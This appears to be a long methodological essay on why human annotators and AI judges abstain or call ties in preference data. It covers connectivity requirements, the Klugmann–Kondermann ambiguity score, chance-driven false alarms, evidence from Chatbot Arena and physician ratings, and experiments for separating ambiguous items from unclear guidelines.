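The model can separate hesitant annotators from difficult items only if shared items link all the annotators. Linacre (2013) illustrates the problem with test results in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, and the same problem arises with abstentions. For example, annotators A and B judge items 1 and 2, while C and D judge items 3 and 4. Each annotator abstains once, and each item receives one abstention. Every abstention rate is 50%, but the four annotators may not be equally cautious. If items 3 and 4 are harder than items 1 and 2, C and D are less inclined to abstain than A and B, and if items 3 and 4 are easier, C and D are more inclined to abstain.

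Software may still produce estimates for such data. According to *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, the program then reports one of infinitely many equally likely solutions. Comparisons within each group remain valid, as do comparisons between criteria if everyone applied all of them.

One way to check for this problem is to draw a line between each annotator and every item they judged. It must be possible to get from any annotator to any other by following the lines. Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, worked out how much overlap is necessary when chance decides who judges what. With r annotators and a similar number of items, the probability that a given annotator judges a given item must be at least roughly log(r)/r. For 1,000 annotators and 1,000 items, that is 0.69%, or about seven answers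 per item. Reliable estimates may need a few times more.

Much of that overlap guards against random assignment leaving some items without an annotator, so a planned assignment needs less. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 listeners each rated four pieces of music. Each listener shared two pieces with the previous listener and two with the next, and the last listener shared two with the first. This connected all the listeners with only two ratings per piece. However, comparisons between listeners far apart in the chain depend on dozens of links, each of which adds some error.

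Frequently changing which annotators are paired can create shorter routes between them. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric*, a paper on clinical exams, recommends at least two raters per candidate and several changes of rater combinations. If a project can collect only one answer for most items, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, suggest having all raters judge the same small set. However, their estimates were more precise when two raters judged every case. Philipp and colleagues used both kinds of overlap. All ten physicians rated a core set of 200 questions, and each of the other questions had two initial raters.

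Some items also need to be judged on more than one criterion. If annotators apply "helpful" only to medical questions and "funny" only to jokes, the model can't separate the effects of the criteria from those of the items. A project with a single criterion can't estimate a criterion term, because a vague guideline that affects every item equally would only raise the overall abstention rate.

Even a well-connected dataset has many items with no abstentions. If each of five annotators has a 10% chance of abstaining, about 59% of items will have none (0.9⁵). Taken literally, the model would give those items a term of minus infinity, and it would do the same for an AI judge that never abstained.

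Wullschleger and colleagues avoid extreme estimates by assuming that the item terms follow one bell curve and the annotator terms follow another. The model learns the centre and width of each curve from the data, and it pulls estimates based on few answers towards the centre. They used this method to study correct and incorrect labels, but it also suits abstentions. A simplified version would add ten imaginary answers to each item, one of them an abstention. An item with no abstentions in five answers would then have an estimated rate of 1/15, or 7%, and an item with two would have 3/15, or 20%.

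### One score for abstention and disagreement

Abstention rates do not measure disagreement among the annotators who answer. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, combine abstention and disagreement in a single score between 0 and 1. Their annotators can choose an explicit "can't solve" option, and they define an item's ambiguity as the probability that one annotator chooses it, or answers but differs from a second annotator who also answers.

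Suppose 40% of annotators choose A, 20% choose B and 40% say "can't solve". The calculation has three steps:

1. The first annotator says "can't solve" with probability 0.4.
2. Otherwise, with probability 0.6, the first annotator answers. Among people who answer, two thirds choose A and one third choose B. Two of them agree with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, so they differ with probability 4/9.
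3. The total is 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/9 = 0.67.

Writing q(A) and q(B) for the shares of all annotators who choose A and B, and u for the share who say "can't solve", the steps simplify to

ambiguity = 1 − (q(A)² + q(B)²) / (1 − u)

With more than two answers, the sum includes the square of each answer's share but not the square of u. In the example, the formula gives 1 − (0.16 + 0.04)/0.6, which is again 0.67. If everyone says "can't solve", the formula divides by zero, so Klugmann and Kondermann set the score to 1.

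An even split between A and B without abstentions scores 0.50, because two annotators have a 50% chance of disagreeing. This may seem low for an item that divides opinion as evenly as possible, so Klugmann and Kondermann offer a normalised version that divides the probability of disagreement by its maximum, 1/2 for two answers. The even split then scores 1.00. In the first example, 4/9 becomes 8/9, and the score rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 8/9 = 0.93.

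| Answers | Original score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% A, 20% B, 40% "can't solve" | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50% A, 50% "can't solve" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% A, 25% B, 50% "can't solve" | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The two versions rank the first two cases differently because they weigh disagreement differently. In the original, each "can't solve" response counts fully, while even the most divided answers count only half, so items with many abstentions tend to rank highest. The normalised version gives an even split as much weight as an abstention. The answers in the first case are not quite evenly split, so its normalised score is just below 1.

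Each version also gives the same score to very different items. The original score is 0.50 both when annotators are evenly split and when half abstain and the rest all agree. The normalised version separates those cases, but it gives 1.00 to every item with evenly split answers, whether nobody abstains or half do. A team could respond to an even split by accepting that opinions differ, and to abstentions by finding annotators who know the subject. To know which response fits, it needs the abstention rate and the amount of disagreement as separate numbers.

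The score also depends on how the team treats ties. If everyone calls two identical responses a tie, the ambiguity score is 0 when "tie" counts as an answer and 1 when it counts as "can't solve". Since a tie is a judgement about the responses, it makes more sense to count it as a third answer alongside A and B.

The measure treats annotators as interchangeable, so an item that happens to go to cautious ones will score too high. Klugmann and Kondermann acknowledge that more elaborate models can account for differences between annotators, and offer theirs as a simple baseline. Despite its name, the measure can also reflect vague guidelines.

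### How often chance produces a high rate

Most items in a preference dataset have too few answers for their rates to be precise. Suppose every annotator abstains on a random 10% of answers, so that no item is harder than any other. With five answers per item, the chance of at least two abstentions is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.081

In a dataset of 10,000 items, about 815 would have an abstention rate of 40% or more by chance alone. If a team found 1,200 such items, chance could account for about two thirds of them.

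| Answers per item | Abstentions needed for a rate of 40% | Items at or above 40% by chance, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 815 |
| 10 | 4 | 128 |
| 20 | 8 | 4 |

Differences between annotators can add false alarms. Suppose fixed teams of five judge the items, and annotators in half of the teams each abstain 2% of the time, while those in the other half each abstain 18% of the time. The overall rate is still 10%, but about 1,130 items would now reach 40% abstention, nearly all of them from the second group of teams. Mixing the annotators at random would bring the number back to about 815, and a model with annotator terms would help identify the items that only look difficult.

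Annotator and criterion rates usually come from hundreds or thousands of answers, so this kind of error is smaller for them. But a criterion's rate also depends on which annotators answered. If 10,000 answers come from only ten people, and two of them are unusually cautious, the rate may poorly predict how often a new group would abstain.

### Thresholds for a single item

Klugmann and Kondermann suggest that teams could filter out items with an ambiguity above, for example, 0.4. How much disagreement that threshold allows depends on the version of the score. If nobody abstains, an item reaches 0.4 when answers split about 72 to 28 on the original version, or about 89 to 11 on the normalised version. If everyone who answers agrees, an item reaches 0.4 on both versions when 40% of annotators abstain.

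A threshold also needs to allow for uncertainty about the true shares. Klugmann and Kondermann express this uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of shares is. They start by treating every set of shares as equally plausible, which for A, B and "can't solve" is written Dir(1, 1, 1). Each answer then adds 1 to the number for the option chosen.

If five annotators give two answers for A, one for B and two of "can't solve", the result is Dir(3, 2, 3). This is the posterior distribution, which combines the starting assumption with the answers. For Dir(a, b, c) with total n = a + b + c, the average ambiguity is

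1 − (a(a + 1) + b(b + 1)) / (n(a + b + 1))

which here gives 1 − 18/48, or about 0.63. The standard deviation is 0.12, and the probability that the true ambiguity exceeds 0.4 is about 96%. The item's abstention rate is much less certain. Two abstentions in five answers make 40%, but a 95% interval from the same posterior runs from 10% to 71%.

Suppose four annotators choose A and one says "can't solve". Putting these shares into the original formula gives an ambiguity of 0.20, well below the threshold of 0.4. The posterior mean is 0.43, just above it. The probability that the true ambiguity exceeds 0.4 is about 57%, so five answers are too few to decide whether the item is above the threshold.

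| Five answers | Score from the raw shares | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 A | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 4 A, 1 "can't solve" | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 4 A, 1 B | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 2 A, 1 B, 2 "can't solve" | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The posterior averages are high for the first three items because the starting assumption already implies an average ambiguity of 0.56. With five answers, only a unanimous vote for A or B brings the average below 0.4. A team that applied this threshold to posterior averages would discard every item with even one dissent or abstention.

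Klugmann and Kondermann prove that the raw score, by contrast, is too low on average unless everyone gives the same response. For an item whose true shares are 40% A, 20% B and 40% "can't solve", the average raw score from five answers is 0.58 instead of 0.67. With only one answer, the raw score is always 0 or 1.

More answers reduce both problems. If 40 of 50 annotators choose A and the other ten say "can't solve", the raw score is still 0.20, but the posterior average falls to 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.06, which puts the item clearly below the threshold. Since few projects can afford 50 answers per item, a team could, for example, keep items with less than a 10% probability that the true ambiguity exceeds 0.4, review those with more than a 90% probability, and buy a few more answers for the rest. These answers should come from new annotators, because the first five may have been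 unusually cautious, and the posterior doesn't account for that.

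## What abstention rates track in real datasets

A project with reliable abstention rates can check what they correlate with, such as question difficulty, the quality gap between responses, annotators' background or the date. Published data allow several of these checks. Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors who don't pick a winner can vote "tie" or "both are bad". The rest comes from physicians and AI judges.

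### Draws on easy questions

Leaderboards for AI models often use rating systems from chess. In one of these, Elo, a draw moves the two players' ratings closer together, on the assumption that the players are about equally strong. Suppose model A has 1,100 points and model B has 1,000. A's expected score is 64%, but a draw counts as only 50%. With a step size of 32, A loses about 4.5 points and B gains the same number.

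In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a draw should change the two models' ratings. If a visitor asks for the capital of Australia and both models answer "Canberra", the question was too easy to separate them, so the draw is no reason to change either rating.

The team tested the idea on three sets of Arena votes: about 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Draws made up roughly 30% to 40% of each set. The team went through the votes in chronological order, used the current ratings to predict each one as a win, a loss or a draw, and then updated the ratings. In a second version, they did not update the ratings after draws.

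Skipping draws improved the predictions of four rating systems, with average relative gains of 0.5% to 3.0% depending on the system. On the search votes, a Bradley–Terry system went from 46.3% correct to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of votes at random made practically no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data. The version that skipped draws was also better at predicting draws, at any given accuracy on wins and losses.

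The draws were therefore poor evidence that two models were equally strong, though they may still carry a little information about strength. The team tested only full updates and no updates after draws, and a smaller update might have worked better than either.

To find out what draws correlate with, Tang and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the text votes and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate each query's difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If other queries end in a draw 35% of the time, the easiest ones do so 48% of the time. The other levels made no clear difference, except that the most subjective queries produced fewer draws. The team suggests this may be because creative tasks provoke stronger reactions.

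The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how often votes ended in a draw. The team sorted all 106,000 votes by the size of this gap and divided them into ten groups. The chance of a draw was about the same in nine of them. In the group with the widest gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely.

This evidence favours equal quality over ambiguous items as the main cause of draws, because two models often give equally good answers to an easy question with a definite answer. If ambiguity were the main cause, draws should be most common on subjective queries, where careful people can reasonably differ, but the ratings from GPT-4.1 suggest they are more common on objective ones.

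Those ratings are also the weakest part of the analysis, since an AI model may rate a query's difficulty differently than a voter would. Easy and objective queries probably overlap heavily, so the two ratios may describe many of the same votes. Another possible explanation is low effort, since someone who types a trivial question just to try the site may not care much which answer is better.

### Draws between close models

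*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports a pattern that seems to contradict this one. Lee studied how many votes it takes to establish which of two models people prefer. That number depends on the margin, which is a model's share of the decisive votes minus one half. A model that wins 56% of the decisive votes has a margin of 0.06, and a study needs about 730 such votes for a 90% chance of detecting that margin.

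In an appendix, Lee reported tie rates for pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4%. Among near-even pairs, with margins of 0.10 or less in either direction, it was 21.1%. The correlation between tie rate and size of margin was −0.575, so pairs with smaller margins tended to have more ties.

Lee left ties out when calculating the margins, so the tie rate did not directly shrink them. Counting a tie as half a vote for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did, would have shrunk them. For example, a model that wins 60% of decisive votes drops to about 58% overall when 21% of all votes are ties. A link between ties and small margins would then be partly a result of the counting method.

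However, the main analysis covers only 34 model pairs, six of them near-even. If the appendix uses the same 34, sampling error alone means the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.29 to −0.76.

The findings conflict partly because the studies used different units of analysis. Tang and colleagues compared single votes, while Lee compared pairs of models, using each pair's average tie rate over hundreds of prompts. The invented figures below show how both patterns can hold in the same data.

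| Type of question | Ties between near-even models | Ties between unequal models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (20% of questions) | 40% | 40% |
| Other (80% of questions) | 15% | 5% |
| All questions | 20% | 12% |

Within each column, ties are far more common on easy questions, as in Tang's results. The bottom row resembles Lee's results. Every pair of models gets a similar share of easy questions, so these questions raise every pair's tie rate by about the same amount. The remaining differences between pairs come from how close the models are.

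But in this example near-even models still tie about 1.7 times as often as unequal ones, while Tang's team found almost no effect of closeness. Their definition of a draw may explain part of the difference. In a larger set of Arena votes, Chen and colleagues counted 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad" votes. The total, 35.7%, is in the middle of Tang's range of 30% to 40%, which suggests that Tang's draws include both kinds of vote. Lee's 11.4% looks more like ties alone. A "both are bad" vote depends much more on whether the answers are acceptable than on how close they are. Adding 17 points to each figure in the bottom row gives 37% and 29%, which lowers the ratio from 1.7 to 1.3. Counting both kinds of vote as draws could also hide an effect of question difficulty, if hard questions produce fewer ties but more "both are bad" votes.

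The models in Tang's data may also have differed less than those in Lee's. In Lee's median pair, one model won 82% of the decisive votes, while the stronger model in Chen's data won only about two thirds. If Tang's votes resemble Chen's, most of the comparisons were between fairly close models, and only the widest gaps would be noticeable. Tang's team also measured closeness with ratings that they updated over time, and any errors in those ratings would obscure the relationship. Lee calculated each margin directly from the votes on that pair.

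Nobody seems to have tested these explanations by applying both methods to the same votes. Lee's evidence, though limited, also supports the explanation that ties occur when responses are equally good or differ too little to notice. In this case, the responses are similar because the models are similar, not because of the question. A developer comparing two versions of the same model should therefore expect many ties, even with good prompts and guidelines.

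Two models may win equally often and still have few ties. If one is much better at code and the other at essays, voters may find almost every choice easy.

### Rejections that rise while the models stay the same

Use of the "both are bad" button partly tracks answer quality. Chen and colleagues divided their pairs of unchanging models into three groups by strength. Voters rejected both answers in 20.4% of votes on the weakest group and 14.5% on the strongest.

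The share of "both are bad" votes rose steadily on the same pairs, which led the team to conclude that voters had become harder to please. Quality can't explain this increase. The simplest evidence for it comes from 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share rose in all 14, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

One possible reason is that the crowd changed, perhaps with early enthusiasts giving way to sceptics. The team checked this by following individual voters. Among about 24,500 voters active for at least a month, the same person became more likely to reject both answers, by 1.90 percentage points a month. Later newcomers were also more likely to reject both. For the same pair of models, the chance that a person's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later that they joined. A changing crowd could contribute to this second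 result but not to the first. However, the log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may sometimes be several people.

The overall figures don't show this rise. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Models improved so much over that period that one drawn from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Better answers should have lowered the share of "both are bad" votes, but voters also became stricter, which kept it about level. A steady abstention rate can therefore result from two large changes that offset each other.

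Since the same shift affected nearly all the models, the team could correct for it. For each model, they used the pairs that did not include it to estimate how much harsher each month's votes were, then subtracted that amount from the votes on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

An annotation project could do something similar by repeating a fixed set of old items in every batch. If abstentions rise on those items too, the cause is the annotators or how they apply the guidelines. This would be a stricter test than the one on Arena, where visitors write new prompts and only the models stay the same. Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, but their data did not include the prompts' text.

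The evidence that voters became stricter doesn't show whether they demanded better answers or got better at spotting flaws. It ends in August 2024, so the trend may have slowed since. It is also somewhat relevant to unclear criteria, because the button does not define "bad" and each voter decides what is acceptable. A written definition might have kept the standard steadier.

### Physicians outside their field

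The ten physicians who rated medical answers for Philipp and colleagues could abstain only if they lacked the expertise to judge. They also marked each question as easy (0), medium (1) or hard (2), and the team grouped the questions by average difficulty.

| Average difficulty | Questions | Abstention rate of the median physician | Range for the middle half of physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1,802 | 2.7% | 0.8% to 4.1% |
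| Above 0.5, up to 1 | 1,266 | 4.7% | 1.6% to 12.7% |
| Above 1, up to 1.5 | 572 | 6.0% | 2.9% to 33.0% |
| Above 1.5 | 160 | 13.7% | 7.5% to 41.3% |

The median abstention rate is five times as high for the hardest questions as for the easiest, and the differences between physicians grow as well. In the second-hardest group of questions, half of the physicians abstained on at most about 6% of answers, while a quarter of them (two or three people) abstained on about a third or more. If the questions were equally hard for everyone, the rates should have risen more evenly.

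The physicians' backgrounds are a likely reason. All ten co-authored the study, and eight list a neurology department as their affiliation. The questions come from flashcards students use to study for a general medical exam, so many would have been outside most of the panel's specialties. Some physicians may have remembered more general medicine than others, or been more willing to rely on what they remembered. The study doesn't report abstention rates by subject, which would test this explanation directly.

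The link between abstention and difficulty is partly circular because the same physicians who abstained also rated the difficulty. A neurologist who knows little about skin diseases may, for that reason, both call a question about them hard and abstain from judging the answers. The physicians also agreed very little about difficulty, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A question with two ratings could reach the hardest group only if both physicians called it hard, so that group will contain many questions that went by chance to two people who didn't know the subject.

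However, the groups reflect more than the raters' own knowledge. Five AI models answered the questions before the physicians saw them. At least one model reproduced the flashcard's answer word for word on 27% of the questions in the easiest group and 10% in the hardest.

The rates for hard questions are also based on fewer separate decisions than ratings. Each question had five answers to judge, and a physician who didn't know the subject probably abstained on all five. In the hardest group, physicians rated an average of about 42 questions each.

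This evidence supports missing expertise as the cause of abstention, but the guidelines made other causes hard to detect. Physicians had no option for marking a question as ambiguous, and the guidelines told them to mark vague answers as incorrect. Physicians could also see the flashcard's answer as they worked, and abstention rates might have been higher without it.

### AI judges

Philipp and colleagues gave the same task to nine AI judges, each of which rated all 19,000 answers. Seven abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and two of those, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained.

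Gemini 3 Flash was also the AI judge that agreed best with the physicians. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, it still differed from their majority verdict on about 12% of answers. Because it never abstained, the team could not use abstentions to decide which of its verdicts a physician should check.

The two AI judges that abstained most were small models, Gemma 3 4B (6.4%) and Qwen3-4B (4.2%). They also agreed least with the physicians, so abstaining was arguably most warranted for them. But their abstentions weren't concentrated on the harder questions. Gemma's rate was between 5% and 8% at every level of difficulty, and Qwen's was highest on the questions that the physicians found easiest. Only OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano abstained noticeably more on the hardest questions, where its rate was still just 1.4%.

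The prompt may have discouraged abstention, because it described each AI judge as a person with medical expertise and then told it to abstain only if it lacked that expertise. The team did not try a prompt without the expert role, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also ran the models at or near the lowest available reasoning settings, and more reasoning might have changed how often the models abstained.

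Other AI judges abstain far more often. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 openly available models compare pairs of short arguments on debate topics. The models judged 13,952 pairs on each of three criteria: logic, persuasiveness and how well the argument helps to settle a disagreement. They could answer "A", "B" or "Tie". For comparison, the team used an older dataset in which one crowdworker had judged each pair on each criterion. These workers chose A in about 47% of cases and B in about 40%, so roughly one in seven judgments were ties.

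One of the models, Mistral-7B, must have answered "Tie" far more often than that. It matched the workers only 27% of the time with a plain prompt, and 22% with a prompt that told it to consider several aspects of each criterion first. An AI judge that always answered "A" would have matched them 47% of the time, and one that always answered "B" about 40%. Reversing the workers' preferences could also produce such low agreement, but the ranking of arguments based on Mistral-7B's choices had a modest positive correlation with the workers' ranking. The only remaining explanation is frequent ties. If its other answers were no better than random picks between A and B, ties made up over half of its answers with the plain prompt and about 70% with the longer one. If those answers were better than random, the shares were higher.

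A third prompt added three worked examples for each topic, one of which showed a tie between two arguments of nearly equal quality. Agreement with the workers rose to 39%, though it varied widely between the three criteria. By the same calculation, as few as 15% of the answers may now have been ties, which is close to the workers' own rate. Only the prompt had changed. The examples may have shown the model how similar two arguments should be before it calls a tie.

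Some of the ties that Ocampo and colleagues recorded came from unstable answers. They ran each model three times and took the majority answer, but if the three runs produced "A", "B" and "Tie", they recorded a tie. For a larger model, Mistral-22B, this happened in 7.75% of comparisons with the worked examples. In the data, these ties would look the same as a considered verdict that two arguments are equally good.

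Mistral-7B, by contrast, gave the same answer in all three runs of every comparison, so repeating the question would not have revealed its tendency to call ties. Both studies suggest that the choice of model and prompt is a major cause of abstention by AI judges. A developer who replaces an AI judge or edits its prompt partway through a project can therefore expect the abstention rate to change, even if the new items are just like the old ones.

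## Telling ambiguous items from unclear criteria

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a high abstention rate may come from ambiguous items or unclear criteria. These causes are hard to separate because whether an item is ambiguous depends on the instruction annotators are given, and a better instruction may remove their doubt.

### Ambiguous under which rule?

The question "Is there a dog in this image?" becomes unclear when the image shows a wolf, a statue or a stuffed toy. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) reports an experiment on such images and describes ambiguity as an interaction between items and guidelines. A team that trains cars to avoid animals may want wolves to count as dogs, while an online shop may want only toys to count. Many of these images become easy to label once annotators know what the labels are for.

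In the experiment, crowdworkers searched the web for images that the question left unclear. One sent a Chihuahua with the tag "toy dog", from which the researchers learned that small breeds are called toy dogs. The researchers decided how to label some of these images and added them to the instructions for new workers. Those workers then sorted 40 images in six versions of the task. These examples improved accuracy more than randomly chosen ones, and short written tags worked better than pictures.

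The gain depended on the kind of image. A ruling on cartoon dogs removed much of the confusion about cartoons, but accuracy on wolves and foxes rose less, because workers also had to recognise the species. Pradhan and colleagues call an image ambiguous if even an expert wouldn't know how to label it. They would call a wolf difficult instead, because an expert who knew the rule could label it.

An item is ambiguous if careful, qualified annotators would still hesitate or disagree after receiving the best instructions the team could write. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that a dark shape could be a dog or a bag, and no definition of "dog" will help. If better instructions would have removed the doubt, the criterion was unclear. A team can test this by revising the rule. If the doubt disappears, the old rule caused it. If the doubt remains, the item may be ambiguous, or there may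 be a better rule that nobody has thought of yet.

People who prepare data for self-driving cars report both unclear criteria and ambiguous items. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an expert recalls guidelines that did not define which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators interpreted the word differently. A participant in *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) considers unambiguous requirements impossible because "images are inherently ambiguous". Both can be right, because a rule that anyone within five metres of the road is relevant would settle most cases, but not whether a shape behind a parked van is a person.

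Researchers use the word "ambiguity" in conflicting ways. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, apply it to instructions that contain too little information, and speak of "impossibility" when the data contain too little. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They list three more sources of trouble:

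- error, when annotators don't follow the instructions
- subjectivity, when the answer depends on personal values or beliefs
- identity, when the wrong kind of annotator answers, such as an AI model in a study of human preferences

All five can look alike in the finished labels but need different remedies. Harvey and colleagues warn that managers often treat widespread disagreement as error and refuse to pay, which doesn't fix an unclear instruction. Three of the ten interviewees believed some of their items were truly ambiguous but still needed a single label for each.

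### Agreement from an arbitrary rule

One objection to the definition of an ambiguous item is that some rule can always remove the doubt. For example, the rule "If in doubt, prefer the shorter response" would settle nearly every pair, so almost no items would count as ambiguous.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, showed how much agreement a rule can produce. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

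| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators were assigned to groups at random, so the detailed guidelines almost certainly caused the rise in agreement. But the annotators who gave their personal views may have understood the tweets and disagreed about what is hateful. Röttger and colleagues say that guidelines of this kind encode one chosen belief. High agreement shows that annotators can apply that belief consistently, but it doesn't show that the belief is right.

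Restricting what counts as a clarification answers the objection. A rule clarifies the criterion only if it describes what the team wants from the finished model, for reasons that don't depend on how well annotators agree. Preferring the shorter response makes sense for an assistant that runs on a watch, but it is arbitrary if the only reason for it is to settle disagreements. Röttger and colleagues point out that writing a belief down at least lets people examine it and object. The team can also ask the people who commissioned the data to judge some of the pairs the rule settled, without showing them the rule. If they often prefer the response that loses under the rule, the rule has produced agreement on the wrong answers.

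One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues faced this choice while marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The team marked longer passages because annotators would agree more. As a result, a remark that a lawyer made three times in one exchange counted only once, although repetition may influence the people who hear it.

Sometimes a team has no good reason to prefer either response. If the team knows nothing about the user, a long bread recipe and a short one may both be reasonable answers. The team can then treat the item as ambiguous and record both responses as acceptable instead of inventing a rule.

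### What each cause predicts

Abstention rates also rise when responses are equally good, or when annotators lack expertise or make little effort, so a diagnosis has to compare at least five causes. Each cause should produce a different pattern in the records.

| Cause | Across items | Under another criterion | Across annotators | Over time | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous items | Concentrated on particular pairs | Often remains, especially if the prompt is unclear | Careful people hesitate, experts included | Returns when the item returns | "It could mean two things" |
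| Unclear criterion | Widespread, or concentrated where one clause applies | Falls if the other criterion is clearer | Affects most people who apply the criterion | Changes when the guidelines change; may fall as people form habits | "The instructions don't cover this" |
| Equal quality | Concentrated on similar responses | Remains unless the responses differ on the new criterion | Affects most people, experts included | Rises if the models become more alike | "Same quality" |
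| Missing expertise | Concentrated on certain subjects | Falls if the criterion needs no special knowledge | High for outsiders, low for specialists | Falls if annotators learn the subject | "I don't know the subject" |
| Low effort | Highest on long items | Highest where checking is slow | Often concentrated in a few people | Rises late in a session | "It would take too long", or a random click |

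No single column is enough to identify the cause. Abstentions concentrated on medical questions are equally consistent with ambiguous items and missing expertise, as the physicians' ratings of exam answers showed. Only the column for annotators separates the two. The causes can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, gives the example of ambiguous language that people from different groups interpret in systematically different ways.

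The column for time is easy to misread. Pradhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators' interpretations of the same guidelines changed during a project. If abstentions under a vague criterion fall from 20% in the first week to 8% in the third, the annotators may have come to agree on what the criterion means, or each may have settled on their own interpretation.

### Two datasets with the same rate

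Suppose five annotators judge each of 1,000 pairs, which makes 5,000 answers, and 1,000 of the answers are abstentions. The overall rate is 20%.

In case A, annotators abstain 800 times on 250 of the pairs, or in 64% of the 1,250 answers for those pairs. On the other 750 pairs, they abstain 200 times, or in 5.3% of 3,750 answers. In case B, annotators are equally likely to abstain on every pair.

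Even in case B, the pairs won't all have a rate of 20%, because each has only five answers. If every annotator abstains with probability p and each item has n answers, chance alone gives the item rates a variance of

p(1 − p)/n

which is 0.2 × 0.8/5 = 0.032. In case A, the same kind of chance variation within the two groups of pairs adds up to about 0.019. The gap between the groups contributes another 0.065:

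0.25 × (0.64 − 0.20)² + 0.75 × (0.053 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.065

The total is about 0.084. With 1,000 pairs, the figure for case B would rarely fall outside 0.029 to 0.035 by chance, so a team could easily tell the cases apart. A simple count also shows the difference.

| Abstentions on a pair | Pairs in case A | Pairs in case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 572 | 328 |
| One or two | 240 | 614 |
| Three or more | 188 | 58 |

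If p is the overall abstention rate and n is the number of annotators per pair, chance alone would give the pairs' abstention rates a variance of about p(1 − p)/n. A variance well above this shows that something about the pairs affects how often annotators abstain, provided the team assigned cautious and confident annotators to pairs at random.

### Why concentration is not proof

A gap in the guidelines could explain why 250 items in Case A look ambiguous. Suppose all 250 prompts ask for something the user may regret, like the angry resignation letter, and the guidelines don't cover such requests, though the criterion works well for the other 750 pairs. One extra sentence in the guidelines might then settle nearly all of the 250, so those items would not be ambiguous by the definition above.

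An even spread of abstentions across pairs is equally inconclusive. A vague criterion that affects every pair would produce this pattern, but so would two versions of one model whose responses are always nearly the same, or annotators who abstain at random to save time. The cause could also be a problem with the items, such as an export error that removed the attachments from every prompt.

The team can use the distribution to decide where to look next. In case A, someone should read a few dozen of the 188 pairs with three or more abstentions and look for what they have in common. A shared subject suggests missing expertise, near-identical responses suggest equal quality, and a recurring conflict between two aims suggests a gap in the guidelines. If each pair is puzzling for a different reason, the best guess is that the items are ambiguous. This is still only a guess, because a reader looking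 for a pattern will often find one.

### Re-annotation under two guidelines

An experiment can settle the matter more firmly, because it changes the criterion and leaves the items alone.

1. The team revises the guidelines, using the reasons annotators gave for abstaining.
2. It divides the doubtful pairs at random into two halves, and adds some ordinary pairs to each half.
3. It recruits annotators who have seen neither version of the guidelines, and assigns each of them to one version at random.
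4. Annotators with the old version judge one half of the pairs, and those with the revised version judge the other. Pay, training time and answer options are the same for everyone.
5. The team compares abstentions, disagreement among the people who answer, and the quality of a sample of the verdicts.

Suppose a team does this with the 250 difficult pairs of case A and five new annotators per pair, which gives 625 answers under each version. The abstention rate is 64% under the old guidelines and 24% under the revised ones, a drop of 40 points, so most of the doubt came from the criterion. Ordinary pairs have a rate of about 5%, which leaves about 19 points unexplained. These could come from ambiguous items, missing expertise or gaps in the revised guidelines.

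If the revised version had brought the rate down only to 61%, chance could explain the difference. The team would then have some evidence that the items, or the people judging them, were the main problem. This evidence would be weaker than the evidence from a large fall, because another revision might have worked.

The half with the old guidelines is needed because the result can badly mislead without it. In case B, 58 pairs drew at least three abstentions, and their average abstention rate was 62%. These pairs differ from the others only by chance, so if new annotators judged them under the same guidelines, the expected rate would be 20%. A team that tested only the revised guidelines would credit them with a 42-point fall that would have happened anyway. Even in case A, the rate for the 188 pairs with three or more abstentions would fall from about 74% to 64% without any revision.

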